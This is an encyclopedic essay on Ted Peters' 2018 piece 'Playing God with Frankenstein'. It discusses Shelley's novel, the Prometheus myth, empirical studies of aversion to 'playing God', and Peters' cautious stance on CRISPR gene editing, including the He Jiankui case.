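# Ted Peters' "Playing God with Frankenstein" and the fear of runaway technology

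## The essay, its author and the novel

*Playing God with Frankenstein* (2018) is an essay by Ted Peters, an American Lutheran theologian who has written on genetics and its ethics since the 1990s. It appeared in the journal *Theology and Science* (volume 16, number 2, pages 145 to 150), two hundred years after Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus*. The title combines two common reactions to alarming technology. People say that its makers are playing God, meaning that they are taking decisions or powers that belong to God or to nature, and that they have made a Frankenstein's monster that will escape their control and do harm. People have said both about genetic engineering for decades, and now say them about artificial intelligence too.

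Peters co-edits *Theology and Science*, and the same issue includes his piece on who is winning "the war against science". His website lists both alongside his blog posts and short opinion pieces. IxTheo, a theological bibliography run by the University of Tübingen, classifies the essay under the ethics of science, Christianity and science, anthropology (in theology, the doctrine of what a human being is) and Greco-Roman religions, presumably because of Prometheus.

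Peters had linked the warning against playing God to the fear of runaway technology in print well before 2018, and his position was much the same in 2005 as in 2017. He traces the warning to the Greek myth of Prometheus, though it sounds religious, and says nature has taken the place of the offended god. He sees behind it a fear that a technology will escape its makers and harm them, which he calls "Frankenfear". In genetics, at least, he thinks this fear justifies care but not a ban.

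The argument described below comes from Peters' other writings, not from the text of the 2018 essay, which IxTheo lists as free at the publisher. His writings on genes are the book *Playing God? Genetic Determinism and Human Freedom* (second edition 2002), the encyclopedia entry *Playing God* (2005), the article "Should CRISPR Scientists Play God?", which Noreen Herzfeld reprinted in *Religion and the New Technologies* (2017), and *Are We Closer to Free Market Eugenics?* (2019). On AI, he wrote the chapter "Artificial Intelligence, Transhumanism, and Frankenfear", which he dates to 2018 although he gives 2019 for the volume that contains it. He followed it with *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* (2019) and a research brief with Braden Molhoek, *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence* (2024, revised 2025).

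### Ted Peters

Peters was a parish pastor in Chicago before he became a professor. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists a 1973 doctorate from the University of Chicago, with a thesis on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer and the theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg, and short appointments in South Carolina and New Orleans. In 1978 he moved to Berkeley, California, to teach systematic theology, which tries to set out Christian belief as a connected whole. He has remained there, at Pacific Lutheran Theological Seminary and the Graduate Theological Union, and is still on the clergy roster of the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America. Besides genetics, his many publications cover flying saucers (from 1974 onwards), the Trinity, evolution and nuclear waste.

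Peters' work on genes began with a $450,000 grant from the US National Institutes of Health, on which he was principal investigator from 1991 to 1995. The Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences in Berkeley housed the project, "Theological Questions Raised by Human Genome Initiative". The initiative was the effort to map and sequence human DNA. Peters' book *Playing God?* came out in 1996 (his CV lists 1997). Francis Collins, the geneticist who led the American genome effort, wrote the foreword for the second edition, which added discussion of cloning and stem cells.

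Peters lists later service on the ethics advisory board of the biotechnology company Geron, from 1998 to 2002, and ten years on a standards working group at the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, the state's stem cell agency. He is also a founding member of AI and Faith. So he heard other people make the charge of playing God against research he was watching closely and in some cases advising on. A suspicious reader might find him a little too close to that research, but he had also sat through the practical arguments about safety and consent that the slogan tends to leave out.

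### Shelley's novel

In the summer of 1816, a group of writers took a house on Lake Geneva. According to Nautilus' *Frankenstein in the Age of CRISPR-Cas9* (2017), a volcano in Indonesia had erupted the year before, the ash dimmed the sun, crops failed, and the group sat indoors by candlelight. Someone dared the group to write ghost stories, and Mary's became the novel. She was 18 and already called herself Mrs. Shelley, after her companion, the poet Percy Shelley. The book was published anonymously on 1 January 1818. According to Wheeler's *Mary Shelley's Frankenstein* (2018), the first edition ran to 500 copies in three volumes and was dedicated to the radical philosopher William Godwin, Mary's father.

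Victor Frankenstein is a student from Geneva who discovers how to give life to dead matter. Frankenstein is his name, though people have long used it for the creature he made. He builds a very large man from parts of corpses and brings it to life by a method that Shelley leaves vague, then runs away when he sees what he has done. Interalia Magazine's *AI and the idea of the human* compares this with Genesis, where God at least gives Adam a name, while Victor's creature never gets one.

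Left alone, the creature learns to speak and read by watching a family through a gap in a cottage wall. When it shows itself, one of them beats it. By the time it meets Victor again, it has killed his young brother, and a servant in Victor's household has been hanged for the crime. The creature tells Victor its story and asks him to make it a companion of its own kind. It promises that the two of them will live in the wilds of South America, away from people.

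Victor agrees, sets up a second workshop on an island in Orkney and partly completes the work before changing his mind. In chapter 20, he reflects that the second creature might turn out "ten thousand times more malignant than her mate", and that future ages might curse him for risking the human race to secure his own peace. He also realizes that the pair could have children. He tears the unfinished body to pieces while the creature watches through the window. The creature then kills Victor's closest friend and, on Victor's wedding night, his bride. Victor hunts it into the Arctic and dies there aboard a ship. The creature comes to see the body, says it will burn itself to death, and disappears over the ice.

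Later writers have drawn different warnings from this plot, depending on which part they emphasize. Victor's flight from the laboratory suggests that his fault was neglect, and that the creature might have been harmless if he had stayed. The scene in Orkney is much closer to modern fears of runaway technology. There, Victor weighs a small chance of enormous harm from something that could multiply without him, and he decides to stop. He loses nearly everyone he has left because of that decision, which makes it hard to draw a simple rule from the book.

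### The modern Prometheus

Shelley's subtitle refers to Prometheus, a Titan, one of the older race of Greek gods. Peters tells the story roughly this way in the 2005 entry. Zeus, the chief of the gods, was in a bad temper while he made the world, and he kept fire from its inhabitants, so the first humans lived in the cold and dark. Prometheus, whose name means something like "forethought", saw that fire would warm houses and let people forge tools and so live differently from animals. He crept into the heavens, lit a torch from the sun and brought it down. Zeus chained him to a rock, where an eagle fed on his liver. In the usual Greek telling, the liver grows back, so the punishment has no end.

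Peters draws the moral that people who overrate themselves and enter the realm of the sacred bring about their own destruction. The Greek word for this fault is hubris, and Peters uses "the Promethean myth" to mean the pattern of overreaching through knowledge and then suffering for it.

Origins' *Mary Shelley's Frankenstein* mentions other versions of the Prometheus myth, including one in which he teaches people medicine and science and another in which he makes a human being out of clay. The clay version fits Victor better than the theft of fire does, since Victor's offence is to make a man, but Peters' retelling leaves it out. The theft is more useful to him because fire is a technology and his concern is who may have it.

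The two stories also differ in who does the punishing. Zeus punishes Prometheus himself, but no god appears in *Frankenstein*, where the creature does the harm for reasons it explains at length. Origins nevertheless reads Victor as a challenger of God, while Peters has nature take Zeus's place. Shelley partly supported the religious reading in the introduction she added in 1831, where she called it frightful for any human being to mock the work of the Creator. By then, thirteen years after the first edition, the story had already been a success on the stage.

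### What people mean by "playing God"

In ordinary speech, "playing God" is an accusation. People say that a doctor with one ventilator and two patients has to play God, as does a couple choosing between embryos or a government that sprays the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. They usually mean that the decision was not for human beings to make, or not for these particular people, and a good result does not fully answer that objection. Saying only that a procedure is dangerous is a different complaint, which better evidence could settle.

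People can talk about "playing God" without believing in God. Peters begins his entry by remarking that the phrase looks like a theologian's but has become a secular one, about the powers that science and engineering give people to understand and control the natural world. He also collects examples of its use as praise. H. G. Wells's novel *Men Like Gods* (1923) describes an advanced society whose members live as demigods. The inventor Buckminster Fuller published *No More Second-Hand God* in 1963, and five years later the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a handbook of the American counterculture, told its readers that they were gods and might as well get used to it. These examples are exceptions, however. In *Are We Asking Our Scientists to Play God?*, on the Counterbalance website, Peters writes that people who use the phrase generally want to inhibit, if not shut down, some line of research or medical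 treatment, most often in human genetics. His book goes further and calls "Thou shalt not play God" a campaign slogan.

The phrase "playing God" has no role in the plot of Shelley's novel. The 1931 film did more to link the phrase to Frankenstein. When the creature's hand begins to move in the film, Frankenstein shouts that now he knows what it feels like to be God.

### The bicentenary

By 2018 the comparison of *Frankenstein* with gene editing and AI was almost automatic. A Lawfare review of an annotated edition for "Scientists, Engineers, and Creators of All Kinds" looked back on the many books, articles, symposia, exhibitions and films marking the novel's anniversary. Nicholson's *The modern Prometheus*, on the Oxford University Press blog, attributes the novel's continued relevance to its treatment of scientific advance and artificial intelligence. *Playing God*, from the Hastings Center,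 a bioethics institute, reports on a public event in Washington called "Spawn of Frankenstein", with gene editing and AI as the modern cases. The Center's speaker there interpreted "playing God" in a secular sense.

The fullest of these pieces, Briggle (2017), *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern "Monsters"?*, came out three days before the anniversary. It compared Shelley's novel with Goethe's 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Goethe's apprentice also starts something he cannot stop, but his master comes home in time to cancel the spell, while no one does this in *Frankenstein*. Briggle, a philosopher at the University of North Texas, asked which of the two stories had foretold the present, and cited inventors who seemed to fear it was *Frankenstein*. Jennifer Doudna, one of the scientists behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, had described nightmares in which Hitler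 asked her to explain the technique. Elon Musk had compared work on AI to summoning the devil.

Peters had already brought genes and intelligent machines together a year before the essay, on the first page of an article on CRISPR. The article appeared on 7 April 2017, and Herzfeld placed it first in her collection. It opens with Liam Scarlett's ballet *Frankenstein*, which was new in 2016 and on the San Francisco Ballet's programme the following year. Peters quotes the programme on abandonment, the risks of tampering with the creation of life and the power of love, and asks whether gene editing will lead the next generation into the same kind of tragedy. He then cites Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. The article goes on to recommend proceeding with caution.

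All of this was still in the future when the essay came out in 2018. IxTheo had catalogued it by the middle of June. According to Contending Modernities' *Reading Frankenstein in a Time of Germline Editing*, sixteen first-year students at Saint Anselm College were meeting to discuss Shelley's novel on the morning of 26 November, when news broke from China. The scientist He Jiankui had announced two live births from embryos whose genes he had edited with CRISPR.

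## How the Frankenstein story and "playing God" express fear of technology

### The Promethean pattern

Peters summarizes the pattern most briefly on the first page of "Should CRISPR Scientists Play God?", the article that Herzfeld reprinted: human beings seize a power, their pride takes them too far, and nature makes them suffer for it. He adds, "This is not my position," but says people repeatedly voice it in discussions of genetics.

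In this story, the suffering is a punishment. Peters writes that for those who accept the story, no amount of risk assessment can protect us, because the offence is entering "the sacred depths of nature" at all.

Peters calls the pattern a myth, by which he means a set of assumptions through which people filter new information before they put it into words, not a falsehood. Opposite sides can use the same myth. People who fear Prometheus tell scientists to stop, while Simon Young, a transhumanist, urged his readers in 2006 to "seize the torch of Prometheus with both hands". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Peters links this enthusiasm to the "technological imperative", the belief that if we can do something, we should. He says he wants to avoid both myths.

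It is less clear that Peters' opponents think the way he describes. He quotes Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, remarking that not everyone likes the idea of "man playing God", and the theologian Paul Ramsey, who wrote in 1970 that men should not play God before they have learned to be men. He also quotes Jim Eckman, a religious commentator, who pointed to the obvious potential for abuse and thought it might be wise not to edit genes at all. None of the three mentions nature striking back in these quotations, so Peters has added that part of the myth himself. Many secular people also share Eckman's worry about abuse. The full myth fits Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology, fairly well. In Peters' piece on Counterbalance, Rifkin calls for "the resacralization of nature".

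### Three meanings of the phrase

In the CRISPR article, Peters finds at least three meanings in "playing God". People apply the phrase to scientists who uncover nature's hidden workings, such as the geneticists who sequenced human DNA. They also apply it to doctors who hold the power of life and death, such as one with two patients and a single ventilator. Finally, they apply it to scientists who alter life and so influence the evolution of the species. An example would be removing the gene for Huntington's disease, which destroys the nervous system, from eggs or sperm so that no descendant would inherit it.

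"Playing God" is an accusation mainly when it refers to altering life. Few people want to stop scientists from learning how cells work, and a doctor in an emergency has to make a decision. But in a Time/CNN poll that Peters cites, 58% of people thought changing human genes was against the will of God.

An earlier essay by Peters worded this meaning differently, as "substituting ourselves for God", according to the summary in Counterbalance's *Playing God with Our Evolutionary Future*. Substituting oneself for God is an attitude, and a modest geneticist could alter life in a laboratory without having it. Peters' defence of genetic engineering depends on this distinction. He thinks people may change living things, but that pride is dangerous, particularly when scientists confuse their knowledge with the wisdom to use it.

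### Unfinished creation

Changing nature would be trespass only if God had drawn a boundary around it, and Peters denies that God has. In the CRISPR article, he argues that for people who believe in the Bible, only God is sacred. Because what God creates is distinct from God, neither the natural world nor the human genome is divine, and in his view nobody violates God by changing them.

He also thinks creation is still going on. Theologians distinguish creation out of nothing, which only God can do, from continuing creation, in which God keeps making new things. In the essay that Counterbalance summarizes, Peters says God creates above all by giving the world a future. If so, people who alter the world are not spoiling a finished work.

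Peters describes the human role in continuing creation with a phrase from the theologian Philip Hefner, who calls human beings "created co-creators". They are created, so they depend on God and cannot make anything out of nothing. They are also co-creators, because they can influence creation's direction. Peters suggests that being made in God's image may even consist in being creative. He thinks people cannot stop being creative, so ethics should ask what purposes their work serves. In *Techno-Secularism, Religion, and the Created Co-Creator*, he writes that religious communities have a "positive responsibility" to use science and technology for ends that God has appointed.

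This is a good answer to a Christian who thinks DNA is off limits, but a weaker one to secular people, who Peters says have taken over the phrase "playing God." Rifkin appeals to no particular theological principle, so he can ignore Peters' premises. Peters' main argument against him comes from the theologian Cynthia Crysdale, who points out that nature is already changing and producing new things. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether people should alter nature, any more than the constant change in a forest settles whether to cut it down.

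Judging the work by its purpose has its own difficulty, as Shelley's novel shows. Victor Frankenstein believed he was doing good. He hoped to conquer death, and he imagined that "a new species would bless me as its creator". Peters would no doubt point to the pride in that sentence, but it is hard for a proud person to notice his own pride.

### What Victor did wrong

Peters treats *Frankenstein* as a sequel to the Greek myth, with pride as the offence. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued instead, in his 2012 essay "Love Your Monsters", that Victor's crime was abandoning his creature in fright, not making it. The Breakthrough Institute introduced the essay in *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, which says that people should raise their technologies as they raise their children. Archard (2018), then chair of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, similarly wrote in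 a piece also titled *Frankenstein* that Victor failed in the duties of a parent. He called the charge of playing God "more rhetoric than serious criticism".

Eileen Hunt, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, said on the October 2025 WBUR radio programme *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* that Shelley knew the science of her day, went to see scientists demonstrate it and was far from hostile to it. Hunt reads the novel as a study of the dangers of child abuse, in which neglect and cruelty make the creature behave monstrously. But she also called Victor's project "hubristic and Promethean" and said that Shelley was brutally realistic about the dangers of scientific pride.

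In *Unmaking People*, Kakoudaki (2018) objects that the familiar lesson about overreaching scientists who want to play God is not in the 1818 edition. Shelley rewrote key passages in 1831 to make the book more Christian and respectable, and in a new introduction she told readers to think about Victor's ambition and the creature's origin. Kakoudaki thinks this draws attention away from why everyone rejects the creature. He attributes his misery to isolation and abuse, never to his artificial body, and tells Victor, "Make me happy, and I shall again be virtuous."

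Kakoudaki is persuasive about the religious language, but some of the hubris was already in the first edition. Its title included "The Modern Prometheus", and Kakoudaki quotes Victor's hope, from that edition, of pouring "a torrent of light into our dark world". MacWilliams, in *Science Playing God*, also notes that Shelley at times encourages readers to see a man who usurps God's role and falls.

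A writer in The New Atlantis argues that hubris and abandonment cannot be separated in this way. Victor makes a person for his own glory. While he works, he thinks about new species and the salvation of mankind, but never about the creature as someone who will need care. When it opens its eyes, he is disgusted and blames it rather than his own actions. On this reading, playing God makes ordinary parental responsibility impossible, so Latour's advice to make the creature and then love it comes too late. The writer sees the same fault in the Orkney scene. Victor was right not to make the companion, but he was again thinking about the human species rather than the lonely person who had asked him for help.

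If Latour and Archard are right, their reading weakens Peters' description of the fear more than it weakens his advice. The harm in the novel would come from neglect that Victor could have avoided, so the novel would not support a ban on making things, which Peters opposes anyway. But the story he describes would be a popular legend and not quite Shelley's. Greely distinguishes the novel, which is about duties of care, from a stage play in which Frankenstein dares too much and presumes to claim divine powers. He thinks modern bioscience should mainly follow the novel, while paying attention to the public appeal of the "myth of presumption." Peters is writing about that appeal, and a widespread misreading is still good evidence of what people fear.

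Peters would still need to add something about what makers owe to the people they make. His advice in the CRISPR article is about assessing risks, while the creature complains about how Victor treated him once he was alive. This theme appears in the ballet programme Peters quotes, which puts abandonment first.

The objection from The New Atlantis is more serious for Peters. Its writer quotes Ramsey's complaint about doctors who transfer their responsibility from their patients to "that celebrated non-patient, the human species". Peters, according to Counterbalance, wants a future-oriented theology that does not give priority to people who already exist. To the New Atlantis writer, that would sound much like Victor. Peters could reply that future people are also people, and that a child born with Huntington's disease is not an abstraction. The writer's conclusions about embryo research also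 depend on treating embryos as persons, which many admirers of the novel would not accept.

### Whether the charge is religious

In the CRISPR article, Peters calls the warning pagan rather than theological, but Hopkins (2002), in *Protecting God from Science and Technology*, found the same Promethean worry among Christians.

The philosopher Hopkins distinguishes two complaints that sound alike. Traditional criticism of hubris condemns an attitude. The builders of the Tower of Babel sin by trying to reach heaven, though they cannot succeed and pose no danger to God. In what Hopkins calls Promethean criticism, people can acquire divine power, and using it is wrong. He quotes a Southern Baptist statement that human cloning "aims to usurp God's prerogatives as Creator". A prerogative is an exclusive right, which God would not need if humans were unable to do the same thing. His best example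 is Senator Mark Hatfield's 1994 editorial in *Christianity Today*, "Stealing God's Stuff". The cartoon beside it showed a burglar with the key to a safe marked "PROPERTY OF GOD".

Hopkins thinks this kind of criticism makes God smaller. He jokes that parents used to tell a child that only God could make a tree, and now they would have to say that the United States government permits only God to make one. He also tells of a preacher in rural Minnesota who threatened his congregation with hell for putting up lightning rods, because thunderbolts were God's to throw. A fourteen-year-old boy in the congregation wondered whether a steel rod could really defeat God's will.

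Hopkins and Peters agree that the worry about stealing from God is bad theology, but Hopkins' evidence makes it harder to call it pagan. He even finds the worry in Genesis. God punishes Adam and Eve for their disobedience, but he expels them so that they will not eat from the tree of life and live forever. At Babel, God remarks that nothing people propose to do will now be impossible for them. Peters says in the CRISPR article that the Promethean myth is not a major theme of scripture, and the closest parallel he offers is a proverb about pride. The Genesis passages are much closer, and Christians who share the worry could reasonably cite them.

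The science writer Philip Ball called the phrase "playing God" a "cliché mouthed mindlessly" in 2010. Mizrahi quotes him in *How to Play the “Playing God” Card* and tries to give the phrase a use. He sets out the argument that we should not play God, that using a certain technology amounts to playing God, and that we therefore should not use it. To test the second premise, he compares human beings with the God of traditional belief, who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. He asks whether the technology could get out of human control, whether it could have unforeseen consequences, and whether people could misuse it. The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the argument. People who use the technology anyway are pretending to have power, knowledge or goodness that they lack, and atheists can make this objection as easily as believers.

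Almost everything fails this sensible list of questions, including cars and kitchen knives. The philosopher John Weckert had objected that if only the consequences matter, talk of playing God adds nothing to ordinary risk assessment. Mizrahi replies that his argument rests on the comparison with God and makes no claim about causes. That reply seems weak, since each of his questions is about something the technology might cause. The Catholic philosopher Joseph Vukov keeps more of the original accusation. In a passage that Our Sunday Visitor's *Technology results in 'playing God' if it denies reality* quotes, he says that playing God means "pretending to be something we are not". This is close to Peters' older wording about substituting ourselves for God. By Vukov's definition, a maker who admits the risks would not be playing God.

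Mizrahi's reading also doesn't fit one of his own examples well. A respondent in a 2018 Pew survey objected to reviving extinct animals because nature had selected them for extinction, and added, "We have no right to bring animals back and play God." Mizrahi interprets this as a worry about what might go wrong. But the respondent was talking about rights and treated nature as a judge, much as Peters would expect. Mizrahi does say that he is proposing how people should use the phrase, not describing how they do use it.

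### Measuring the aversion

Two American psychologists, Waytz and Young (2019), tried to answer that separate question in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*. They report seven studies, which they believe are the first systematic ones on the subject. Ball, despite his scorn, had described playing God as "assuming powers beyond our station or our ability to control", and they started from that definition. For some of the studies they wrote a scale of seven statements, such as "playing God is morally wrong", and averaged how strongly each person agreed. In the table, r and β both range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and either end means a perfect one. A minus sign means that more of one thing went with less of the other.

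| Study | People recruited | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | Half rated how far 19 procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God. The other half rated how acceptable they were | Procedures that looked more like playing God were less acceptable (r = −0.50) |
| 2 | 365 | Rated four practices on both questions | Genetically modified organisms −0.45, childhood vaccines −0.43, military drones −0.25, technologies that warm the climate −0.17 |
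| 3 | 304 | Filled in the scale, then made funding decisions for government agencies | More averse people gave less to the National Science Foundation (β = −0.30) and more to the Department of Defense (β = 0.21) |
| 4 | 275 | Filled in the scale, then kept 30 cents or gave to charity | More averse people gave less to stem cell research (β = −0.13). Just over half of all participants kept everything |
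| 5 | 306 | Filled in the scale, then divided 30 cents between two charities fighting vitamin A deficiency | More averse people favoured the charity that did not use genetically modified rice (β = −0.13) |
| 6a | 494 | Compared an established scientific procedure with a new one that reduced its risks | On seven-point scales, the new one looked more like playing God (3.36 against 3.09) and less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26) |
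| 6b | 903 | Made the same comparison, or a similar one about sentencing drug offenders | Novelty raised the playing-God rating in science (3.77 against 3.51) but not in law (2.64 against 2.66) |
| 7 | 890 | Wrote about themselves or someone else playing God, or about cooking a meal, then rated the 19 procedures | Acceptability was 4.06 and 4.04 after writing about playing God, and 3.82 after writing about a meal |

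These results mostly support Peters' view that the phrase "playing God" has become secular. In general, neither religiosity nor belief in God explained why people who were averse to playing God disapproved of science. However, four of the seven statements on the scale mention God, and the effect in the rice study was no longer significant once Waytz and Young controlled for religion and politics together.

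They also found some support for his idea that nature has taken the place of the offended god. People who believed in a natural order that nobody should violate tended to be more averse to playing God. In a pilot study, though, people distinguished playing God from tampering with nature. They thought airline executives who conspired to fix prices were doing only the first, and drivers whose cars give off carbon monoxide only the second.

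The comparison of old and new procedures is harder to fit into Peters' account. If people feared only harm, they should have preferred the procedure that reduced the risks, but they liked it slightly less. The difference was under a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and some participants may not have believed what Waytz and Young told them about the risks. Still, the result suggests that "Frankenfear" is not the whole explanation and that people partly object to the act itself, as Peters says of those who treat nature as sacred.

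The essays from the last study show that people use "playing God" loosely outside debates about science. One person remembered deciding as a child which garden bugs to kill, another had felt like a goddess when she gave birth, and a third mentioned running a small business. Only about a fifth of the examples involved science. Many of the others were about life and death, the sense Peters associates with doctors.

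Waytz and Young think that recalling such cases made playing God seem less novel and so made the scientific procedures more acceptable. They excluded anyone who could not think of an example, leaving 217 and 208 people in the two groups that wrote about playing God and 318 in the group that wrote about cooking. People who easily remember playing God may already have been more relaxed about it. Waytz and Young checked the imbalance and concluded that it did not explain the result.

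## Gene editing and the advice to proceed with caution

Waytz and Young found that people liked a new scientific procedure slightly less than an old one, even when the new one carried less risk. Peters thinks people should judge a procedure by its risk. He argues this most fully in "Should CRISPR Scientists Play God?", a 2017 article that Herzfeld reprinted. CRISPR is a gene-editing method that scientists have used since about 2012.

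CRISPR adapts a defence that bacteria use against viruses, as Ormond et al. (2017) explain in *Human Germline Genome Editing*. A short piece of RNA guides an enzyme, usually Cas9, to the stretch of DNA that matches it. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell's repair of the cut can disable a gene or insert a sequence the scientist supplies. The method is cheap because the scientist only has to change the RNA to target a different gene. Peters describes an archer shooting Cas9 arrows at targets in the DNA. The comparison is sound, but he wrongly takes the targets to be repeated sequences that human DNA once picked up from bacteria. Those repeats are in bacterial DNA, and a scientist can target almost any human gene.

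### Patients and descendants

Most medical gene editing changes somatic cells, which are all the body's cells except eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them. The patient's children therefore don't inherit the change. Peters' example is an experimental treatment for lung cancer. Doctors take out some of the patient's T cells, which attack tumours, remove the PD-1 gene that holds them back, and return the edited cells to the body. They can check the cells before returning them. Injecting the editing tool into the bloodstream is riskier, because it may miss the right cells. Peters compares somatic editing to taking out an infected appendix and finds no serious ethical argument for forbidding it.

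Germline editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos, and descendants inherit the result. Peters uses the example of Huntington's disease, in which a gene on chromosome 4 repeats three DNA letters too many times. Editing the germline could spare every later child in an affected family, and scientists might then turn to some 2,000 other genetic diseases. Peters says this sounds like a great idea, but bioethicists had objected two decades earlier that genes work together like the gears of a Swiss watch. Taking out one set might wreck the rest, and nobody knew whether it would. Peters answers "Yes, but not yet" to germline editing.

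The watch comparison is weaker for Huntington's than Peters allows. Shortening the repeat to its usual length would give the child a version of the gene that most people already carry. The comparison fits better when an edit produces something new.

### Red, green and yellow lights

Peters sorts the ethical positions by the colours of a traffic light. The red light is the anti-play-god position, which would stop germline editing. He places Leon Kass here, along with the bioethicist George Annas, who asked whether CRISPR might open the way to a new eugenics that threatened the species. The green light is the position of enthusiasts for the technological imperative. Peters quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson, who wrote in 2014 that humans were about to abandon natural selection and redesign their own nature. Peters expects that regulations and ethics committees would disappear if this side won.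 He recommends the yellow light, which means proceeding with caution, for both somatic and germline editing.

Peters sees no theological ground for a ban, because he holds that the genome is not sacred and that God made people to be creative. He also separates the call for a ban from ordinary concern about safety. Doctors should do no harm, so they should postpone an edit until the risk is low enough, but a lower risk would not satisfy people who accept the Promethean myth.

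But some people have wanted to stop for safety reasons alone. In 2015 Edward Lanphier, the president of the biotechnology company Sangamo, and several colleagues called editing human embryos with current methods dangerous and unacceptable. They also feared that a public outcry would hurt research on somatic editing, which Peters mocks as "I'll be moral if you pay me to be." Still, he treats their view as precaution and says a voluntary moratorium would fit his own advice. So for now, his yellow light would prevent the same births as a ban based on safety.

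The philosopher Michael Sandel's objection has no obvious place among Peters' three lights. According to Locke (2020), in *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing*, Sandel fears that designing children would weaken people's sense of life as a gift, and with it their humility and solidarity. He could hold this view without believing in a sacred genome or a vengeful nature, and a perfect safety record would not resolve his concern. Locke reasonably replies that a cure for genetic disease might outweigh such losses, and that the same reasoning would count against vaccination and caesarean births.

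### The precautionary principle

Peters bases the yellow light on the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental policy that he had already connected with gene editing in *CRISPR, the Precautionary Principle, and Bioethics* (2015). In the 2017 article he quotes UNESCO's version, under which people should act to avoid or reduce morally unacceptable harm that is plausible but uncertain. He prefers the Wingspread statement, which he attributes to a 1992 United Nations conference, although it dates from 1998. This statement also places the burden of proof on those who propose an activity, so a clinic that wanted to edit embryos would have to show that doing so was safe.

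The advice to proceed with caution could block a new treatment for a very long time. Peters softens it by calling precaution temporary and the duty to heal permanent. At some point, he says, researchers "need to leap forward".

He sounds stricter in *When Do We Edit the Human Genome?* (2019), a short piece for Georgetown University's Berkley Center. There the principle requires people to postpone a risky activity until they know enough to avoid or reduce the harm. He argues for waiting because CRISPR sometimes misses its target and damages other genes, and because even an accurate edit may cause trouble generations later, when nobody can correct it. Yet he then advises, "Proceed with caution, but proceed." The two instructions are compatible if laboratory research continues while clinical use waits, and Peters says roughly this in another article that year.

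### He Jiankui's twins

That article, *Are We Closer to Free Market Eugenics?*, appeared in the journal *Zygon* after He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos in November 2018. He Jiankui had tried to disable the girls' CCR5 gene, which HIV uses to enter immune cells, one day after in vitro fertilization. Peters wrote that the girls would be protected from HIV for life if the claim held up. It held up poorly, since the edit reached only some of the embryos' cells, and other cells may contain unintended changes. Alta Charo, who served on the US National Academies' committee on genome editing, called the work "misguided, premature, unnecessary and largely useless". A Chinese court later sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

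According to Peters, the main objection was safety. He lists edits that miss their target, embryos with a mixture of edited and unedited cells, and consequences that might take generations to appear. He describes the matter as one of "the Frankenfear at playing God with human health and well-being". The committee had already published seven principles for such research, including due care and transparency, but he remarks that they had no means of enforcement.

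In 2017 Peters wrote that neither Prometheus nor Frankenstein should dictate our ethics. Two years later he listed Frankenfear alongside his own reasons for caution, using the term for a sensible worry about unknown harm to children. These statements are compatible because he rejects only the myth's belief that nature will punish any intrusion, however careful. Evidence can reduce the fear that remains without that belief, and his advice is the same in both articles. But if Frankenfear can be this reasonable, some of the people he assigns to the red light may mean only this same worry when they say "playing God".

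### Who could pay

Peters' other objection in *Zygon* is about fairness. Governments ran twentieth-century eugenics, which led to forced sterilization in the United States and genocide in Germany. Peters expects the market to drive the next attempt. Richer parents would buy edited genes first, and over time their descendants might become a separate class, the "genrich", above the "genpoor".

Many ethicists would allow gene editing for therapy, which restores normal health, and forbid it for enhancement, which goes beyond normal health. Peters finds the line between them blurry. He asks which side dental implants fall on, and predicts that clinics would relabel enhancements as therapy to sell them. What counts as normal would also shift as more people edited their children's genes. He still ends up near the usual position, with "Therapy yes. Enhancement, maybe not."

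The twins show how blurry the line between therapy and enhancement is. Peters calls the edit "strictly therapeutic", though neither girl was ill. The geneticist Arvin Gouw pointed out that it might also have enhanced them, since experiments on mice had linked the loss of CCR5 to better memory. Gouw added that no single gene determines intelligence or even eye colour, so parents are a long way from being able to choose either.

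Fairness is a problem for therapy too. A family that can pay to remove Huntington's disease gains at least as much as one that buys a few centimetres of height. Checking for safety would not help, because only the rich may be able to afford a safe edit. The UNESCO version of the precautionary principle covers harm that is "inequitable to present or future generations", but the Wingspread version, which Peters prefers, does not mention inequity.

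Gouw and Peters later edited a book, *The CRISPR Revolution in Science, Religion, and Ethics* (2025). It returns to enhancement and germline editing, and adds patents and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. It also examines what gene technology means for human nature in particular religious traditions. In an endorsement of the book, Bethany Sollereder of the University of Edinburgh welcomes its attention to Hinduism, space exploration and biopolitics. The wider range of religions is useful because Peters' case against a ban starts from the biblical belief that only God is sacred.

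### How often people raise the objection

"Playing God" is a minor argument in the professional debate. *The ethics of clinical applications of germline genome modification*, a review by Van Dijke, Bosch and colleagues, covers 180 articles. Locke reports that "playing God" appeared as an important reason against germline editing in 13 of them, or about 7%. Locke also gives the total once as 160, but the review's abstract confirms 180. The abstract does not count mentions of "playing God", so the figure of 13 relies on Locke's report.

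The review covered articles published between January 2011 and June 2016 and found 90 reasons for germline editing and 79 against. Most of the authors were ethicists, journalists or biomedical scientists. The search used only MEDLINE, a medical database, so it would have found few articles by theologians or by people like those who answered the Time/CNN poll. The 7% therefore shows how seldom professionals use the argument, but it is little evidence of how many people find it persuasive.

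Locke thinks scientists should answer it anyway. One of his replies is that CRISPR makes refusing to edit a choice too, so people who refuse also control their children's genes and are playing God just as much. But critics object to designing children, and someone who leaves a child's genes alone has made a decision without designing anything. Locke is more convincing when he says that many critics would be satisfied if scientists showed they could use the power responsibly.

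### When to stop

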